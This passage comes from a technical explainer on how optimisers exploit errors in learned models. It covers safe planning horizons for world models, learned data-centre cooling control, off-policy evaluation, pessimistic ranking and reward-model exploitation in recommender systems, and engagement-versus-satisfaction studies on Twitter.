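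The theorem still applies when we consider only the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best total reward, or only nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful proxy reward without reversals almost always exists for a finite list of policies. World models have no such guarantee, but the counterexample in the 2026 paper doesn't involve exploitation. Every possible world model ranks the example's three policies in the same correct order, so no imperfect ranking exists.

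A model can rank two policies in the wrong order without leading to a bad choice. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 3 and 2, and the model predicts 9, 2 and 3. The model reverses the second and third, so it is exploitable, but a planner still picks the first, which is the best. Reversals among policies whose true values are all within 0.01 of the best can lower the true value of the choice by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will pick the worse policy of the pair or that the loss will be large.

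### How far ahead a plan can safely look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a relaxed version of exploitability that excludes trivial reversals. A pair of dynamics is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if one policy scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another in the real system but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in the world model. A short enough planning horizon can prevent this.

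Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The sum $h = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any set of next states. A known result, the simulation lemma, then limits the error in any policy's total reward to

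$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

For example, a robot might earn 1 point for every step it stays on a path. The model predicts that a certain action always keeps the robot on the path, for a total of $h$. In reality, the action makes it fall off for good with probability $\delta$ at each step, so the true total $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-\delta)V$, which gives $V = h/(1+(h-1)\delta)$. The model therefore overestimates the total by exactly $B$.

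If the two dynamics disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way, the errors for the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. They can't add up to more than $2B$, so no such disagreement is possible when $B \le \varepsilon$. The longest effective horizon that meets this condition is called the safe horizon. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ gives a quadratic equation in $h$, and with $m = (1+\varepsilon)/2$ its positive solution is

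$$H = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

| Largest one-step error, $\delta$ | Limit on the error in total reward, horizon 10 | Same, horizon 100 | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 91 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 50 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 | 33 |

Cutting the model's error to a tenth extends the safe horizon only about threefold, because for small errors the horizon grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Within the safe horizon, the policy with the highest predicted total is also at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, since neither policy's predicted total is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The relaxed definition alone would not guarantee this bound. If the true totals are 10 and 2 but the model predicts 5.0 and 5.1, the gap between the predictions is too small to count as a reversal for $\varepsilon = 1$, yet choosing the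 second policy loses 8.

The formula is exact for the worst case but can be far too conservative for a particular system. In two of the paper's examples with a horizon of 10, it gave upper bounds of 8.8 and 8.5 on the size of reversals, while the largest real ones were 0.66 and 4.35. It also needs a value of $\delta$ that holds for every state and action, including those missing from the data, and held-out tests can't provide one. If a machine's next state is certain, a model that predicts a different state has a $\delta$ of 1 however small the difference, so the safe horizon is only $1+\varepsilon$. The earlier limit based on distances between states is more useful for such machines.

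### Cooling data centres

Engineers have used learned models to control real cooling equipment, with strict limits on what the models could do. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that regulated temperature and airflow on the server floor of a large data centre by adjusting fans and the flow of cold water. To collect data, the system varied each setting in small random steps within a fixed safe range for a few hours. It then fitted a simple linear model, used it to plan ahead, and replanned as new measurements came in. The system kept conditions on the floor within bounds and ran more efficiently than the existing controllers.

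The limits on each setting kept the plans close to the data, and frequent measurements stopped prediction errors from building up over a long plan. A linear model with a few well-explored inputs also has far fewer errors for a search to exploit than a neural network that predicts thousands of image features.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports later trials by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, which makes building-management systems. The trials took place at two commercial sites rather than in data centres, and the learned controller had to respect each site's operating constraints. It saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. These figures come from live operation, so they don't depend on the predictions of the model that chose the settings.

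## Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which films, products or posts to show each visitor. It learns mainly from records of how visitors responded to its earlier recommendations, so its past choices affect the next model's training data. Each record contains a context $c$, such as the visitor's history, the item $a$ shown, and a reward $r$, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The logging policy, $\pi_0(a\mid c)$, is the policy that chose the items in the log.

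Visitors can respond only to products they see. If a shop has 100,000 products and each visitor sees 50 of them, the log covers at most one visitor-product pair in 2,000. Most of those pairs involve popular products, so the shop has a lot of data about a few products and very little about the rest.

The highest observed click rate often belongs to an item that hardly anyone has seen. Suppose a shop shows 10,000 new products once each, and each has a true click rate of 2 per cent. About 200 will get a click, which gives them an observed click rate of 100 per cent. In *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022) point out that a system that ranks by observed rate would prefer such items to ones shown a thousand times with a click rate of 50 per cent. This is the optimiser's curse with very unequal noise across items, so the system makes bad choices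 as well as overestimating click rates.

### Reweighting the log

Before the shop replaces the logging policy with a new policy $\pi$, it would like to know how many clicks $\pi$ would get. Inverse propensity weighting estimates this from the log:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid c_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid c_i)}\,r_i.$$

The propensity $\pi_0(a_i\mid c_i)$ is the probability that the system showed the item. The weight is the density ratio between the new policy and the logging policy, so if the new policy would show an item twice as often as the logging policy did, each click on it counts double. As in the coverage bound, this weighting turns an average over past choices into an average over the new policy's choices. The estimate is therefore unbiased and needs no model of clicks, but the shop must know the propensities, and they must be above zero for every item the new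 policy might show.

The main problem is variance. Suppose the log contains 100,000 recommendations, and the new policy would always show an item that the old one showed once in 1,000 times. Only about 100 records match, and each gets a weight of 1,000. If the item's true click rate is 5 per cent, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Showing the item 100,000 times would reduce the standard deviation to 0.07 percentage points.

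Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, states that if rewards lie between 0 and $M$, the variance of the estimate is at most $M^2B/n$, where $B$ is the average squared weight under the logging policy. $B$ is 1 if the new policy matches the logging policy, and 1,000 in the example.

Ranked lists make this much worse, because each ordering counts as a separate action. There are nearly $10^{30}$ ways to fill ten places from 1,000 items, so almost no logged list will exactly match one the new policy would show. Real systems may also be nearly deterministic, or so complicated that nobody can work out the propensities.

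Analysts often cap the weights to reduce the variance. In the example, a cap of 100 would cut the estimate's standard deviation to a tenth, but it would also lower the average estimate from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Capping is a crude form of pessimism because it makes policies that rely on rarely shown items look worse. Another approach starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted log only to correct their errors. This "doubly robust" estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right, though large weights can still make it noisy.

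Chapagain penalises the variance directly by choosing the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi) - \lambda B(\pi)$. The method is for two-stage recommenders, in which a candidate generator picks a short list and a ranker chooses from it. A new generator can bring in items that the old system rarely showed, so a policy can have a high estimated value but little data behind it. In simulations and an application to film ratings, when estimated value and support in the log conflicted, the method chose policies with better support. Chapagain doesn't claim that these policies always have the highest value.

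### Cautious estimates of click rates

A shop that doesn't know the propensities can instead predict clicks with a model and rank products by a lower confidence bound. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, which extends their 2021 paper, tested this with ridge regression. From a Bayesian point of view, ridge regression gives both a prediction and a variance for it. If $x$ describes a visitor and product, and the rows of $X$ describe the past cases, the variance is proportional to

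$$x^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}x,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method keeps coefficients small. If each product has only its own coefficient and $\lambda = 1$, this is $1/(n_a+1)$ for a product that the system has shown $n_a$ times. The standard deviation is then about 22 times as large for a product with one showing as for a product with 1,000.

The researchers ran the experiment in RecoGym, a simulated online shop. The logging policy recommended products in proportion to how often the visitor had already viewed them, and in some runs it chose a random product a fixed share of the time. That share ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The shop had between 10 and 250 products. In the main test of disappointment, the model learned from 10,000 simulated visitors, who received about 800,000 recommendations. They then used the model to choose recommendations for another 10,000 visitors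 and compared the predicted click rates with the true ones.

With 250 products and no random recommendations, choosing the product with the highest ordinary prediction gave a click rate of 1.6 per cent. The model had overestimated that rate by 5.2 percentage points. Ranking by the lower bound eliminated the average overestimate and raised the click rate by 28 per cent, to about 2.0 per cent. The ordinary model's predictions were slightly too low on average over its training data, so checking its average error there would not have revealed the problem.

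Pessimism helped most when the shop had many products, little training data and few random recommendations. When the logging policy chose entirely at random, pessimism still reduced disappointment but hardly changed the click rate, because the model was about equally uncertain about every product.

A simulator gives the true click probabilities, which are unknown in a real shop, and lets researchers repeat the test under many conditions. But its simulated visitors follow a simple mathematical model of taste, and its catalogue has only 250 items, while real ones can contain hundreds of thousands. Jeunen and Goethals also note that more caution always lowers disappointment but isn't guaranteed to bring more clicks.

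Cief and colleagues extend the idea to ranked lists by using click models, which describe how people read a list. In the cascade model, a visitor starts at the top and stops at the first attractive item. If item $a_k$ attracts the visitor with probability $\theta_{a_k}$, the probability of a click somewhere in a list of $K$ items is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\theta_{a_k}).$$

Replacing each $\theta$ with a lower bound gives a lower bound for the whole list. With three items whose estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the list's estimated value is 0.72. If the items' lower bounds are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the list's lower bound is 0.57. The system needs only one bound per item, so 1,000 bounds cover all $10^{30}$ lists.

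One lower bound that Cief and colleagues use for an item is its observed click rate minus $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n_a)}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times the item was shown and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is too high. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is −0.22 for an item with one showing and one click, and 0.46 for an item with 1,000 showings and 500 clicks, so the second item ranks first. They report that pessimistic ranking beat both propensity weighting and ordinary estimates on four real datasets. The method assumes that the click model is right. If people skip around the list, the bound for the list may be wrong even when every item's bound is correct.

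### A reward model no better than an average

Some newer recommenders work like language models. They read a user's history as a sequence and predict the next item the user will choose. A recommender trained this way imitates all past behaviour, including when people clicked by accident or chose films they disliked. Developers can try to improve it the way they improve chatbots, by optimising it against a reward model, which here predicts ratings.

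Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, tested this on four datasets. Two contained film ratings from the website MovieLens, one with 6,040 users and 3,706 films and the other with 138,493 users and 26,744 films. The third contained Amazon ratings of 695,762 books by 811,227 users, and the fourth was private data from Netflix.

On the three public datasets, the reward model had a higher squared error than predicting each item's average rating for every user. The errors were 1.22 against 0.92 on the smaller MovieLens dataset, 0.896 against 0.890 on the larger one, and 1.11 against 0.73 on the books. On the Netflix data, the reward model's error (2.49) was lower than that of the item averages (2.57) but higher than that of predicting each user's own average rating (2.41). Most users had rated only a small part of the catalogue,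 so the reward model had little information about how they would rate the rest.

Chidambaram and colleagues then optimised recommenders against this reward model in two ways. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of recommendations, and the reward model's scores determined which of each pair was treated as better. The test cases were items that users later chose and rated at least 4.5 out of 5. The hit rate in the table is the share of these items that appeared in the recommender's top ten. The predicted rating is the reward model's average score for the recommendations.

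| Dataset | Measure | Imitation only | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, smaller | Hit rate | 24.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| | Predicted rating | 3.87 | 4.48 | 3.37 |
| MovieLens, larger | Hit rate | 30.4% | 21.4% | 3.7% |
| | Predicted rating | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.40 |
| Amazon books | Hit rate | 5.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| | Predicted rating | 4.28 | 4.45 | 4.86 |

On the book data, both methods raised the predicted rating while the hit rate collapsed, as one would expect if they were exploiting the reward model's errors. But such exploitation can't explain every case. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, DPO lowered both the predicted rating and the hit rate. On the larger one, PPO lost almost a third of its hits while the predicted rating barely changed. Unstable training may have contributed to these failures.

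The hit rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. If a recommender suggests a film the user would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a miss. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warn in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that tests on logged data favour systems similar to the one that produced the log. They give MovieLens as an example, because the site makes its own recommendations. Pure imitation therefore has an advantage in this test. That advantage probably doesn't account for a fall from 24.1 to 1.6 per cent, but only new recommendations to real users could measure the loss of quality.

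### Learning from observed ratings only

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend an alternative that doesn't use a reward model. The recommender continues to learn by imitation, but each past example counts in proportion to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is the rating that the user actually gave. Training maximises

$$\sum_i \exp(r_i/\lambda)\,\log\pi(a_i\mid c_i).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a 5-star film counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as a 3-star film. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it counts about 55 times as much, and with a very large $\lambda$ all examples count almost equally. The ideal result has the same form as the KL-penalised policy, with the observed reward in place of the model's prediction.

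This raised the hit rate above that of pure imitation on all three public datasets, to 27.1, 32.4 and 6.4 per cent. Weighting examples in proportion to their ratings did almost as well, with 26.1, 31.6 and 6.3 per cent. But on the Netflix data, exponential weights gave about twice the hit rate of proportional ones. Results on the public datasets were best with $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 1.

With a learned reward model, a recommender can get credit for an untried item just because the model overrates it, which is probably what happened with the books. Chidambaram and colleagues say that their method can't reward hack because it doesn't use such a model, but this is true only in the narrow sense that it avoids that error. The observed reward can still be a poor proxy for what people want, and the method then trains the recommender towards the proxy. Suppose people watch an infuriating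 video for 10 minutes and regret it, and watch a useful one for 6 minutes and are glad they did. If the reward is minutes watched and $\lambda$ is 2, each infuriating video counts 7.4 times as much as each useful one. The test in the paper couldn't detect this kind of problem, because it used the same ratings to define success.

Noise in the ratings can also mislead the method. Suppose similar users see two films equally often. Half of them give the first film 5 stars and half give it 1, while everyone gives the second film 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the average weight is 76 for the first film and 55 for the second, so training favours the first, although its average rating is only 3. Weights proportional to the ratings would favour the second. The exponential increases the influence of unusually high ratings, which is the opposite of what a pessimistic method does.

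The paper does prove a limit on the harm from noisy ratings. If the noise is independent across items and has a scale of $\sigma$, the new policy's average true rating in a given context is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)}$$

below the logging policy's, where $N$ is the number of items. The limit grows slowly with the size of the catalogue, and Chidambaram and colleagues call it informative even for large ones. But for the larger MovieLens dataset, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows a loss of 5.3 stars on a scale that ends at 5. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this guarantee. Chidambaram and colleagues also expect PPO or DPO to do better where a reward model can reliably judge most of the catalogue.

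### Clicks, watch time and what people want

Platforms usually optimise engagement, meaning user actions the platform can record, such as clicking, watching, sharing and replying. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or spend at least two minutes on a post. Engagement data are plentiful, and people often engage with things they like. But they also click on misleading headlines and reply to posts that make them angry, so engagement is only a proxy for what they want to see.

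Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this difference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

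The next table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of ranking tweets by engagement rather than showing the most recent ones. The out-group is the political side that the reader opposes.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
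| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, engagement ranking was slightly better than showing recent tweets, so the proxy had some value. But participants wanted the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen without it. Their choice of whom to follow doesn't explain this result, because the comparison tweets came from accounts they followed.

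The researchers also tested a ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that participant had judged. Compared with engagement ranking, this selection contained less anger and partisanship, and readers felt happier. It also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. The share attacking the other side stayed about the same, and fewer tweets came from the other side. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, at least for someone who also wants people to see opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

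This part of the study was exploratory, and the choice was limited to about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict the answers for millions of posts from a small number of surveys. A search for the posts with the highest predicted answers could again favour posts whose answers the model overestimates. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

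Many platforms earn money from advertising, which gives them a commercial reason to keep optimising engagement. But using survey answers in ranking doesn't always conflict with that aim. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that it can make people more likely to keep using a service.

### When recommendations become training data

A recommender that retrains on its own log can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose item A has a true click rate of 5 per cent and item B 8 per cent, and the system shows each 20 times. There is about a 12 per cent chance that B gets no clicks while A gets at least one. If the system then always shows the item with the higher observed rate, it will never show B again. B's estimate stays at zero while A's becomes more accurate, and the system gets on average three fewer clicks per 100 recommendations than it would by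 showing B.

Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users. At each step ten new items appeared and every user chose one item, strongly favouring those at the top of the list. The users' tastes never changed. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and others retrained at every step after the first ten. The researchers compared several common methods with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew each user's tastes.

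The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 10, the result is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers looked at how far similarity exceeded its level under the ideal recommender.

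After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. The effect grew with each round, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users who got less value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. The average can therefore hide losses for people with unusual tastes.

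The simulation shows that retraining alone can produce this effect, even if nobody's tastes change, but not how large the effect is on a real platform. The simulated users knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value before choosing it, so recommendations influenced them mainly through an item's place in the list. In a preliminary test, reweighting the log increased the value users got and made their choices less alike.

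### Random exploration and live tests

A system can avoid shutting out item B permanently by sometimes showing items at random. If it makes a million recommendations a day and splits 1 per cent of them evenly between A and B, it shows B 5,000 times. After one day, the standard error of B's estimated click rate is about 0.4 percentage points, small enough to show that B is better. The analyst also knows the probability of each random choice, called its propensity, and can use it to evaluate other policies.

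Exploration is much less informative for a large catalogue. With 100,000 items, the same 10,000 random recommendations a day show each item once every ten days on average, so an item with a click rate of 5 per cent gets one click from them about every 200 days. The smallest propensity is one in 10 million, so a single click could get a weight of up to 10 million. The system therefore still needs a model that learns from similar items, and that model can be wrong about unusual ones.

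Platforms also run A/B tests, which randomly assign some visitors to a new system and the rest to the old one. These tests measure the new system's effect directly, but detecting a small improvement requires a large test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 5 to 5.05 per cent, a platform needs about three million independent recommendations in each group. The optimiser's curse also applies if the platform tests many new systems and launches the one with the best result.

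An A/B test can't reveal a problem that its metrics don't capture. Twitter's own tests showed that people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement instead of recency, but it took a survey to show that they wanted the political tweets chosen by engagement ranking less than those in the chronological feed. A platform could include such survey questions in its live tests, although people's answers are imperfect too.

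Feedback loops can also make a short test misleading. If both versions retrain on a shared log, the new system learns partly from the old one's recommendations, and it may behave differently once all the data comes from its own. People who post may also start writing what the new ranking favours, which changes what users in both groups see. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. They point out that the experiment could not measure how the algorithms had already changed what people post.
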